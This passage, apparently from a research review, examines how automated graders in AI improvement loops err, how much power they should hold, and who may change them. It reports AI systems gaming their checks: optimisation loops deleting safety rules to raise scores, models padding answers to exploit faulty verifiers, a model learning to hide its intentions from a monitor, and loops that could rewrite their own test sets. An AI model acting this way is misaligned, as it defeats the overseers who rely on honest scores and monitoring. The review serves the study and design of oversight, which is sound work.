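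Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and the current instructions on 64 cases that the loop never uses for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the evaluation budget for a loop with 16 cases, and removes the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error falls from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2. A held-out set like PROCTOR's serves this purpose only if its results don't influence which changes the loop keeps. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) adds a useful check by repeatedly scoring an unchanged agent and comparing any reported gain with the range of those scores.

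### When the scorer is a grader

The tasks in both papers had answer keys, so extra cases brought the measured score closer to real performance. With a model-based grader, extra cases bring it closer to the average score the grader would give. If the grader consistently gives higher scores for something that doesn't improve the work, adding cases won't remove that error.

ZayxShawn suggests that PACE could also use preferences between two answers as its wins and losses. Suppose that in 100 typical cases, people prefer the shop's new instructions in 40 and the old ones in 60. The grader prefers the new instructions in 38 of those 40 cases and in 30 of the other 60, for a total of 68. PACE would accept the new instructions after about 60 cases on average. Raising the required stake from 20 to 2,000 would only delay acceptance to about 145 cases. The test would correctly show that the grader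 prefers the new instructions, even though people prefer the old ones.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula. If people prefer the new version in a share π of cases, the grader will prefer it in a share

πq₁ + (1 − π)(1 − q₀),

where q₁ is how often the grader agrees when people prefer the new version, and q₀ how often it agrees when they prefer the old one. The number of cases does not appear in the formula.

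Bias does less harm when a grader passes or fails each version's answers separately and makes mistakes at the same rates for both versions. The measured difference between the versions is then the true difference multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, where q₁ is now the share of good answers the grader passes and q₀ is the share of bad answers it fails. If the grader is better than chance, its mistakes shrink the difference but don't reverse it, so testing more cases helps to detect it.

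A comparison can mislead if the grader makes different mistakes on the two versions. Fiedler found this when Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions. The multiplier was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. On mathematics questions, the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the raw grades put the less accurate model 4.6 points ahead.

Consistent errors can be large even when their cause seems trivial. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that giving a grader mostly "yes" examples raised measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points without improving the grader's agreement with people. Mostly "no" examples did not lower measured accuracy by a similar amount. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the grader's individual verdicts remained unreliable.

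A designer can turn some of a grader's biases into noise. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even a strong grader changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Randomising the order makes this error favour each version equally often, so it averages out over many cases. But randomising doesn't correct for a preference for confident wording if the new version uses more of it.

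Correcting other biases requires human verdicts. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures the grader's error on a small set of cases that people have also judged, then subtracts that error from the grader's average over a larger set. In the shop example, subtracting the 28-point error from the grader's 68% would give the correct 40%.

The human sample limits how precise the correction can be. With 200 human verdicts and no grader, the standard error in this example would be about 3.5 points. Adding unlimited graded cases, with the best possible weighting, would reduce it only to about 3.0. Nearly all the useful evidence therefore comes from the human verdicts, though a more accurate grader would contribute more.

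Human verdicts on one version may not be enough to correct the grader's scores for the next. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on the grader's measured error rates, but Fiedler shows that applying error rates measured on one model's outputs to another's can produce a confident result in the wrong direction. The loop therefore needs human verdicts on outputs from both the current version and the proposed one, and new verdicts when later changes alter the kinds of mistakes the grader makes.

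## What is lost when the grader's power is limited?

Human verdicts are expensive, so designers often restrict what a grader can do instead of correcting its scores. A restriction blocks some of the grader's good judgements along with some of its mistakes. It also gives more power to other checks, which make mistakes of their own.

### One reviewer under two rules

Ali's comparison of two rules for the same reviewer shows the benefits and drawbacks of restricting it. In each task, an agent chooses from seven options and must propose the best one that meets a fixed constraint. A second model reviews the proposal and recommends either the same option or a different one.

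Under the free rule, any recommendation that software can read becomes the decision. The restricted rule also requires the reviewer to prove, in a record that software checks, that the proposal breaks the constraint and that the recommended option meets it.

Ali used two families of 96 tasks. In the spatial tasks, seven parties each have a preferred policy, and one party is protected. Among the options close enough to the protected party's preference, the best is the one with the smallest total distance from all seven preferences. In the portfolio tasks, each option is a set of public projects. The best set has the greatest public benefit among those that stay within a budget and reach enough of a protected group.

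Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B each reviewed three proposals for every task: the best option, one that broke the constraint, and one that met the constraint but was not the best. The table shows how the share of exactly right decisions changed, in percentage points, when the restricted rule replaced the free one.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Proposal already the best | Proposal breaks the constraint | Proposal allowed but not the best |
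|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

On the spatial tasks, each model under the free rule replaced 85 of the 96 best options with worse ones. The restriction prevented this and blocked few improvements, because the reviewers could seldom improve an allowed proposal to the best one (Qwen did so twice and Mistral six times). The reviewers were much better at this on the portfolio tasks, where Mistral found the best option in 84 of 96 cases, but the restriction blocked all of these improvements.

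The rule determines the direction of the effects in the first and last columns, so for those columns the experiment adds only the size. It also shows that asking for proof hardly hindered the repair of broken constraints.

A longer record caused more trouble. When Ali required the record to also include the recommended option's total distance, software could not read 38 of Mistral's 288 replies. Even under the free rule, the share of constraint-breaking proposals that ended up meeting the constraint fell from 100% to 85%.

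### The break-even point

Suppose no proposal breaks the constraint and a share p are already the best. Let c be the share of best proposals that the restriction saves, and u the share of the others that the free reviewer would have improved to the best. The restriction changes the share of right decisions by

pc − (1 − p)u,

so it pays when p is greater than

u / (c + u).

For Qwen on spatial tasks, the restriction breaks even when 2.1 / (88.5 + 2.1), or 2.3%, of the proposals are already the best. For Mistral on portfolios, the break-even share is 87.5 / (40.6 + 87.5), or 68.3%. It is 6.6% for Mistral on spatial tasks and 46.2% for Qwen on portfolios. If half the proposals are already the best, the restriction adds 43 points for Qwen on spatial tasks and subtracts 23 points for Mistral on portfolios.

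Whether a restriction helps therefore depends on the reviewer, the task and the proposals. Restricting a reviewer never helps if it never spoils a good proposal (c = 0), and never hurts if it never improves anything (u = 0). In an improvement loop, a better proposer raises p, which strengthens the case for a restriction, while a better reviewer lowers c and raises u, which weakens it.

Ali also let each model write its own proposals for the spatial tasks. Among proposals that met the constraint, 9.8% of Qwen's were already the best, above its break-even share of 2.3%. For Mistral, 4.3% were, below its break-even share of 6.6%. As the formula predicts, the restriction helped Qwen by 6.3 points and hurt Mistral by 2.1 points, although Mistral's loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

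These figures count only exactly right decisions. A replacement slightly worse than the best counts the same as a terrible one, and an improvement that falls just short gets no credit. The figures also leave out the harm done by breaking the constraint. With equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, the restriction lowered Mistral's share of exactly right portfolio decisions by 15.6 points but raised the share that met the constraint by 4.2 points. Mistral lost about 3.7 exactly right decisions for each violation prevented, which would be worthwhile if the constraint guards against serious harm.

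### Letting the reviewer leave a proposal alone

The original form always asked for a recommendation, which may have encouraged the reviewers to make changes. Ali therefore repeated the experiment on 48 spatial tasks, explicitly letting reviewers keep the proposal, replace it, or escalate if they could not verify the comparison. Neither model escalated. The results under the free rule were as follows.

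| Reviewer | Best proposals spoiled | Broken constraints repaired | Allowed proposals improved to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Mistral | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 30 of 48 |

With the new form, Qwen stopped making good proposals worse, but it also left in place 19 of the 48 proposals that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced all of the best proposals, and in eight cases it replaced an option that met the constraint with one that did not.

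Restricting Qwen made no further difference, because the reworded reply form had already stopped the changes that the restriction would have blocked. For Mistral, the break-even share rose from 6.6% under the old form to 62.5 / (100 + 62.5), or 38%. Rewording the form can therefore change whether a restriction is worthwhile.

Both models were small, and Ali ran them in compressed form on artificial tasks with seven options and a known best answer. A stronger reviewer might spoil fewer good proposals and improve more of the others. The break-even shares are specific to this setup, but a designer can estimate c and u for another system by giving its reviewer proposals of known quality.

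### Good changes refused

Replacing a model-based grader with a fixed check may not improve accuracy. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, compared two ways of marking an airline's customer service agent, and judged both mainly against the final state of the database. A model-based grader failed 21% of the successful sessions and passed 10% of the unsuccessful ones. A fixed check that compared the agent's actions with a reference list failed fewer of the successful sessions (12%) but passed more of the unsuccessful ones (21%). The comparison covered only 20 tasks, and all the grader's mistakes came from at most three of them.

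Other fixed checks reject a lot of good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, each with tests from the original developers' fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), or about one in six of the full set. OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

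In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one description explained only one bug in a mathematical function, while its tests covered three.

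How much a faulty test harms a loop depends on the acceptance rule. If the incumbent and the candidate both fail the test, the loop loses only a little information. But if the incumbent happens to pass and the candidate fails, a rule that forbids any new failure will reject the candidate, however much better it is elsewhere.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

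A simple threshold can also refuse correct work. One of Wahi's checks compares the set of words A that an agent quotes from a contract with the set B that a human reviewer marked. The quotation passes if

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.5,

which means that the words in both sets must be at least half of the words in either. Suppose the reviewer marked 60 different words and the agent quotes only the 25 that matter. The overlap is 25/60, or 0.42, and the agent fails. If it quotes all 60 plus 50 irrelevant ones, the overlap is 60/110, or 0.55, and it passes.

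A blunt rule against memorising test cases would have a similar drawback. If it banned specific numbers from new instructions, it would also block genuine legal limits, so PROCTOR leaves this judgement to its grader.

Graders can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five language models often rejected correct programs. Asking them to explain their verdicts and propose fixes led to more wrong rejections, though fewer wrong approvals. The paper's remedy is to run both the original program and the model's proposed fix on extra tests before trusting the objection. Like Ali's restricted rule, this counts an objection only when evidence supports it. Limiting a grader's veto in this way could save good changes.

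The loss of good changes is likely to be the largest cost when correct work can take many forms and most proposals are good.

### Qualities the checks do not measure

A check can be right about what it measures and still accept poor work. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. They would have rejected about half the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. (They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had in fact adopted.)

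The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. A loop that relies on tests alone could therefore fill a project with code that its maintainers do not want. METR did not let the agents respond to comments, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. METR also did not test whether a grader would have predicted the maintainers' decisions.

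METR found less evidence than OpenAI did that tests reject good work. The maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. The two results are compatible because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and those problems are especially likely to have faulty tests.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, notes that a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is wrongly accepted if the aim is sound reasoning. Similarly, a patch that passes its tests may be a success for someone who wants a bug fixed but a failure for whoever has to maintain the code.

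In a pilot from *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, an agent edited a website to increase sign-ups from simulated users. Removing the email verification step brought in seven more sign-ups, but the grader rejected the edit because they would be unverified. A rule that counted only sign-ups would have accepted it.

The grader still made poor decisions overall. It rejected 37.5% of the edits that increased sign-ups and accepted 40% of those that did not. After six rounds, the sites averaged 113 sign-ups when the measured count was used to choose edits and about 87 when the grader chose them, with three runs of each. A designer could keep using the measured count and make email verification a requirement, but only after someone had noticed that verification mattered.

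More test cases can make this kind of neglect worse. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) reports on 411 loops that edited an agent's instructions. In most of them, a proposer tried to delete one safety rule at a time. In one setting, the agent cleaned up old computer files and locks, and following the safety rules used up some of its limited steps. It completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four rules and 100% with none.

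A strict statistical test that counted only completed tasks left 7 of 12 loops without adequate protection, because deleting the rules did raise the score. In a variant where one rule lowered the score by less, all six loops stayed protected with 20 tasks per decision, but all six lost protection with 40. The larger sample made the benefit of deleting the rule easier to detect, while the score still didn't measure the harm.

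Protecting the rules also reduced task success. Freezing the text of the most important rule kept all six loops safe and lowered success by 5 percentage points. Requiring the agent to stay safe after any single remaining rule was removed also kept all six loops safe, but lowered success by 35 points.

A grader might not have been a better safeguard. In a separate test, So and colleagues asked a model to flag rewrites that weakened a safety check. Of the 17 rewrites it flagged, 13 had replaced the check with a stricter one, so a veto based on those flags would mostly have blocked safety improvements.

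Neglecting unmeasured qualities is likely to do the most harm when the score covers only a few of the work's many valuable qualities, especially if the omitted ones take time or effort to achieve.

### Slower progress

A loop that cannot accept a change on the grader's opinion has to wait for other evidence. With 40 tasks per decision, the strict test used by So and colleagues accepted an edit with a real gain of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, while the greedy gate accepted it 96% of the time. At those rates, a loop would need to test such an edit about 12 times on average before accepting it, instead of about once. Loosening the test's error level from 5% to 20% raised the acceptance rate from 8% to 54%, but the test then also accepted 17% of edits that deleted a safety rule when the remaining rules hid the loss.

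Requiring a second approval blocks more good changes, and a queue for human review delays those that pass. These losses matter most when good changes are common and bad ones are easy to reverse. One example is the early rounds of a loop that starts from a basic instruction, as in Hu and Tang's experiments.

However, a change can affect tasks before it is reversed. Wang and Qi found that restoring a saved copy of an agent's instructions brought back its earlier behaviour, but that three accepted changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while they were in force. The case for moving quickly is therefore stronger in a test environment than in a live service.

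### Optimisation shifts to the checks

When a grader loses its influence, the loop selects for whatever passes the remaining checks. Under Wahi's overlap threshold, an agent that quotes too much does better than one that quotes only the relevant words, so a loop would tend to make quotations longer even if no grader made a mistake.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the software's release notes. A loop that used such tests would favour models that had seen the answers during training over models that were better at programming.

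*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied this shift by training models against coded checks with a deliberate fault at one stage. Some faults resemble ordinary shortcuts, such as checking only the final outcome or using an outdated policy. One trained model learned to pad its answers, and the padding didn't show in an overall accuracy score.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers in mathematics often reject correct answers, especially from stronger models. Model-based checkers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training. The paper recommends using rules where they rarely make either kind of error, and combining them with models elsewhere. Moving power from a grader to a rule may therefore reduce exploitation but cause more correct answers to be rejected.

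The main drawback in long runs is likely to be that the proposer exploits the checks, particularly if it is capable and can see the tests. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* cites the benchmark SpecBench, in which the gap between coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests grew steeply with task length.

Someone therefore has to keep auditing the checks, and models may not be enough. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The review led by AI agents, under a researcher's supervision, put the figure at 4.1%, and OpenAI concluded that this review undercounted faults. A team that relied on the agents could leave many weak tests in place for the loop to exploit.

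## Who may change the grader and its powers?

Auditing the checks does little good if the loop can rewrite them afterwards. In the earlier example, the shop's new instructions passed 48 of the script's cases and the old ones passed 50. If the gap came from two refund cases, a loop that can edit its test set could delete them, and both versions would then pass 48. It could also lower the required score by two. Either edit would get the new instructions accepted without changing the grader's official powers.

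A limit on a grader therefore holds only if the loop cannot write to anything the decision depends on. The decision depends on the grader's model and instructions, the rubric, the test cases and their answers, the acceptance rule and the records of past decisions. It also depends on the code that reads the grader's replies, as Wahi's gutted rubric showed.

In the harness that Tayebati and colleagues built, the agent's tools cannot reach the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases or the record of accepted rules. They assume that the agent is not trying to get around these controls, and they do not defend against an agent that manipulates the evaluator or stores new behaviour where the gate does not check. Even with write protection, an agent can still produce work that misleads the grader.

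PROCTOR gives a language model a more limited way to relax a check. The model, called the Critic, can raise the limit on edits to five by reporting that existing rules contradict each other. Wahi calls the check deterministic, but its limit can depend on the Critic's diagnosis.

A grader can also change without anyone on the team editing it. A supplier may update a hosted model without changing its name, or the grader may read from a library of notes that the loop updates. A team can detect such changes by having the grader mark the same old outputs before each run and investigating if the marks move more than usual.

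### Frozen, recalibrated and changing graders

Someone will eventually have a good reason to change the grader. Designers can refuse all changes during a run, recalibrate the grader at intervals against new human judgments, or let it change along with the system it grades.

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen grader | Scores from different months are comparable | The proposer can keep exploiting the same weakness |
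| Scheduled recalibration | People can correct the errors they recognise | Errors can build up between checks |
| Grader that changes with the system | It can still separate good from better as the work improves | Grader and system can drift in the same wrong direction |

Replacing a frozen grader makes old and new scores hard to compare, but a team can separate the effects by having the new grader mark the old version of the system too. If A and B are the old and new versions, and G₁ and G₂ are the old and new graders' average scores, the total change is

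G₂(B) − G₁(A) = [G₂(B) − G₂(A)] + [G₂(A) − G₁(A)].

The first bracket is the change in the system, measured by the new grader, and the second is the change in the grader. If the shop's score rises from 78 to 85 in a month, but the old instructions score 84 under the new rubric, only one of the seven points comes from better instructions.

The timing of recalibration matters as much as the number of labels. Suppose a loop accepts ten changes a day, and the share of bad ones rises from 5% to 25% just after a check. If the next check is 20 working days later, the loop will have accepted about 40 extra bad changes. Checking every five days would limit this to about ten but require four times as many human verdicts. A proposer finds the grader's weaknesses by making attempts, so it is better to schedule checks by the number of drafts the grader has judged than by the calendar.

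The labels also have to come from the system's current outputs, and the team should set some of them aside when adjusting the grader. Good results on the tuning cases may not justify giving a grader more power, as Wahi's code-quality grader showed.

Even a sensible redesign needs this kind of evidence. Wahi proposes replacing the single code grader with four roles. An Examiner lists the facts without scoring them, an Advocate argues for a high score, a Challenger argues for a low one, and an Adjudicator decides. If the Challenger's claim of a critical resource leak proves correct, the robustness score cannot exceed 2 out of 5. This might correct the leniency Wahi observed, but Wahi has not tested it and warns that debate can increase confidence without increasing accuracy. The existing grader should not approve its own replacement, because a lenient grader may mark proper strictness as an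 error.

Letting the grader change continuously is the riskiest choice for acceptance decisions. The earlier results from DynamicRubric and VeriFine show why designers want it, but both systems relied on human rankings or annotations from outside the grader. Without such outside data, the grader may learn to give high scores to whatever the system produces, even as the system learns to produce whatever scores well. A designer can get much of the benefit by letting the changing grader rank drafts and having a fixed test or a recalibrated grader decide which to accept.

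### Delegating power by class of change

A team can give a grader more power over changes where mistakes affect few people and are easy to undo, and require a longer record of good decisions before giving it the same power over other changes. The following schedule for the shop is one way to do this.

| Change | Effect of undoing it | Grader's power | Correct approvals needed | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
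| Instructions in a test copy | Complete; no customer saw the change | Accepts alone | 29 in a row | Engineer who runs the loop |
| Instructions for a tenth of live customers | Restores the text, but not replies already sent | Accepts if the script's cases also pass | 59 in a row | Customer service manager |
| Refund limits, shared skills or model weights | Cannot recover refunds or undo what other agents have done | Can only veto | 299 in a row before the team considers more | Manager and a separate risk officer |
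| Grader, rubric, test cases or acceptance rule | Leaves past decisions in doubt | Reports only | No record is enough | Two people who do not run the loop |

The numbers come from a simple test. If a share e of a grader's approvals are wrong, the chance of n correct approvals in a row is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

A team can be 95% confident that a grader's error rate is below 10% after 29 approvals without a mistake, below 5% after 59, and below 1% after 299. A grader with an error rate at the limit would have less than a 5% chance of going that long without a mistake. If the team allows one mistake, the required numbers rise to 46, 93 and 473.

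These standards are demanding. The grader in the earlier example judged 90% of changes correctly, yet 8 of its 26 approvals were false commits. For only 10% of its approvals to be false commits while it still approved 18 good drafts, it could approve only two of the 80 drafts that were not improvements. A qualified grader can also fall below the standard without changing, if a worse proposer sends it more bad drafts.

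A grader can build its record before it has any power. It gives a verdict on each draft, another process makes the decision, and people later check every draft the grader would have approved. The shop's loop produces one draft a night, so if the grader approves one in five, 59 approvals will take 295 nights. A faster loop could collect them in a day, but 59 approvals of nearly identical edits would be weak evidence of how the grader handles anything else, so the team should spread the sample over different kinds of change.

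The people checking the record make mistakes too. If they wrongly fault one sound approval in 20, even a perfect grader has only about a 5% chance of having 59 approvals in a row pass the check. If they miss half of the bad approvals, a grader with a 10% error rate will appear to have a 5% error rate. Someone therefore has to recheck every apparent mistake and a sample of the approvals that passed. The team also needs to check some of the grader's rejections, or a grader could qualify for promotion by approving only the most obvious improvements.

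PROCTOR's scorecard is a useful starting point for the written record. For each round it lists the pass rates on training and held-out cases, the number of retries, any warning of overfitting, the result of the mechanical checks, the Teacher's decision and reason, and a summary of the patch. The harness by Tayebati and colleagues also records the case, measure and improvement that justified each accepted rule. A record meant to support delegation should also include the versions of the grader, rubric and test cases, because a good track record applies only to the version that produced it. When the team replaces the model behind the grader, it can run the new model on stored drafts whose outcomes are already known, though these drafts may not resemble what the current proposer writes.

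### Withdrawing power

Tayebati and colleagues treat each new rule as provisional until it passes its test. A team can treat a grader's authority the same way, but should never make it permanent.

Suppose people check the grader's approvals in batches of 20 and withdraw its power if three or more in a batch are wrong. A grader with a true error rate of 25% will fail this test 91% of the time. One with an error rate of 5% will fail about 8% of the time, so over many batches even a good grader will occasionally lose its power. That is tolerable if the loop can continue under human approval while the team investigates. The grader's power should also be suspended immediately if it approves a canary case, or if there is a new model behind the grader or a new proposer.

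OpenAI uses this kind of trigger in its own training, though for security breaches rather than bad grades. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers monitor a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference computing it covers.

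Pausing by default is useful because staff can stop without first proving that something has gone wrong, which would be hard to do in half an hour. Under guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026, the pause becomes automatic if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report in Chinese.

Withdrawing a grader's power does not undo the changes it has already accepted. Under the same guidelines, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, and IT之家 gives grading as an example. For an improvement loop, this means recording which changes each version of the grader approved. The team can then restore the last version of the system before the fault and retest the later changes one by one. Deleting only the bad changes may not work, because later changes may depend on them.

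### Who signs

An engineer who runs the loop can act fastest and probably understands it best. But if the engineer is judged by the loop's reported progress, a stricter grader or a harder test set will make the engineer's work look worse. A separate risk officer has less reason to favour a lenient grader but will take longer and may rely on the engineer's explanation. The schedule above therefore leaves small, reversible decisions with the engineer and requires two outsiders for changes to the standard.

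OpenAI's guidelines apply a stricter version of this idea to training runs. According to IT之家, they call for several senior people to review the safety documents, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for each to have a veto. The executives in charge of a run should also answer for the safety documents and the response to any incident, and both should count in their performance reviews.

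It also keeps the decision within one company's senior management. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that control does not rest at a single level. The technical staff are the more useful addition for changes to a grader, because a board would rarely have time to read a new rubric and the staff are more likely to notice that it has dropped a requirement.

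Requiring more signatures slows the loop, and the delay does the most harm when the change corrects a known fault in the grader. A team can limit this harm by making it easier to remove the grader's power than to grant it. Any one signer could suspend the grader immediately, but restoring its power or changing its rubric would require all signers to agree. Nobody should be able to switch to a new rubric alone, even in an emergency, because the team can always return to human approval or stop accepting changes.

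### Telling contributors the rules

In PROCTOR, the people who maintained the gate forgot to tell the contributors about it. The shared instructions allowed up to four edits and three examples per turn. The gate, which Wahi's team had written separately, rejected any patch with more than two edits or more than one example, apart from the exception for restructuring. An Optimizer that followed its instructions could therefore have its patch rejected, which explains the two rejections for too many examples.

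The mismatch did little direct harm, because the Optimizer could revise the patch and try again. But someone reading the log might conclude that the Optimizer ignores its limits and give it less freedom, when the problem was in its instructions. A team using such a log to decide how much power a grader should have could make the same mistake about the grader.

Wahi traces the problem to keeping the two sets of limits in different files, with nothing to keep them consistent. The obvious fix is to store each limit once and use that copy in both the gate and the contributors' instructions. The record of each decision can then include the version of the limits that applied.

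Adding a correction to the old instructions may not be enough. In another part of Wahi's work, four test cases timed out because the agent kept trying to open a file without the tools to do so. Wahi added an instruction not to try below the original instruction to read the file, which fixed two of the four. All four passed once Wahi moved the new instruction to the top and stated that it took priority. When a limit changes, the team should therefore remove the old one rather than give the model conflicting instructions.

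Contributors do not need to know everything about the gate. Wahi withholds the list of phrases that PROCTOR uses to detect instructions to open files or run commands, because publishing it would show others how to avoid detection. Held-out answers and canary cases must stay secret for the same reason. But a limit on the number of edits works just as well when contributors know it, and hiding it only makes them waste attempts.

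### What developers disclose about their graders

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research its models lead, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic disclosed this, which helps readers judge the figure, but the ratings are not independent of the company or the models they describe. If Anthropic changed the rating model between two editions of the index, part of any rise could come from the new model, unless Anthropic also used it to rate the earlier work again. The index measures research and does not decide which changes to accept, so it is not evidence that Anthropic lets a grader decide alone.

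One of OpenAI's guidelines is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, also calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks.

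OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model for stating bad intentions taught it to hide them and did not stop most of the misbehaviour. The company therefore tries to separate the model that gives rewards from the model that looks for misconduct, so that training does not teach the system to deceive its monitor. OpenAI's monitors still examine the reasoning where it is available.

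This separation can fail in practice. OpenAI reported that graders had been able to read the chain of thought in some of the training for its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that this had not damaged the company's ability to monitor the models. Still, the episode shows that a policy on what graders may see needs a technical control to enforce it, such as software that removes the reasoning before a transcript reaches the grader.

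Hiding the reasoning also does not make a grader independent in the wider sense, because the grader may still come from the same company and model family as the system and may make the same mistakes about the final answer. A grader that cannot see the reasoning also loses evidence that could expose a correct answer reached by cheating. The rule would be hard to combine with a method such as VeriGate, whose grader scores individual steps of reasoning. The Indian Express adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company, so they would not directly govern a nightly loop that edits a deployed assistant's instructions.

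### Approving a range of changes in advance

If a grader changes often, no single version may be in use long enough to build a track record. One possible solution, from medical regulation, is to approve the procedure for making changes rather than each new version.

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. For devices that use AI, the FDA's guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

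A similar plan for a grader might let the team add examples to the rubric and make small changes to its wording, but not remove safety criteria. It would specify how many new human verdicts each revision needs, what score the revision must reach and how to restore the previous version. The team could then revise the grader every week without two new signatures, if each revision stayed within the plan.

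The law also contains a safeguard against gradual drift. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. An improvement loop could copy this by comparing each new grader with both the current grader and the last version that people fully reviewed. Otherwise, 20 revisions that each make the grader slightly more lenient could all pass.

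The precedent covers only medical devices for the US market, and it applies to a developer's internal loop only when the loop's output becomes a change to an authorised device. It also works best when the manufacturer can describe the changes beforehand. A proposer that can rewrite any part of a system will often suggest changes that no plan covers, and those would still need individual approval.

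### Outside audits

An outside auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, which is hard to do from its published policies alone. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these organisations can use some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training.

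Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. A flawed grader could provide such an incentive, so the question is relevant to how OpenAI rewards its models. But it is narrower than an audit of every grader, and a grader could favour worse work without encouraging subversion.

Apollo is only partly free to publish its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms are much better than silence, but thezvi argues that they fall short of the employee-level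 access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Legal duties may not fill the gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules on frontier AI, applies its risk processes to models deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise from getting around oversight. That might include a model altering its own grader, but probably not a grader slowly becoming too lenient. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge during development, but the institute wants to help industry develop standards rather than impose requirements.

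Some critics doubt that audits can do this job. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a system in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure would approve weak arguments and the company would carry on "with a stamp of approval".

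That objection is serious for frontier models, where the auditors would have to judge an open-ended claim about future behaviour, but less serious for the shop's loop. An auditor could take 50 accepted changes, run them again with the versions of the grader and test cases in use at the time, and have people judge the results without knowing which changes the grader had approved. If the company cannot reproduce those decisions because it kept no record of the versions, that is a good reason to reduce the grader's power.
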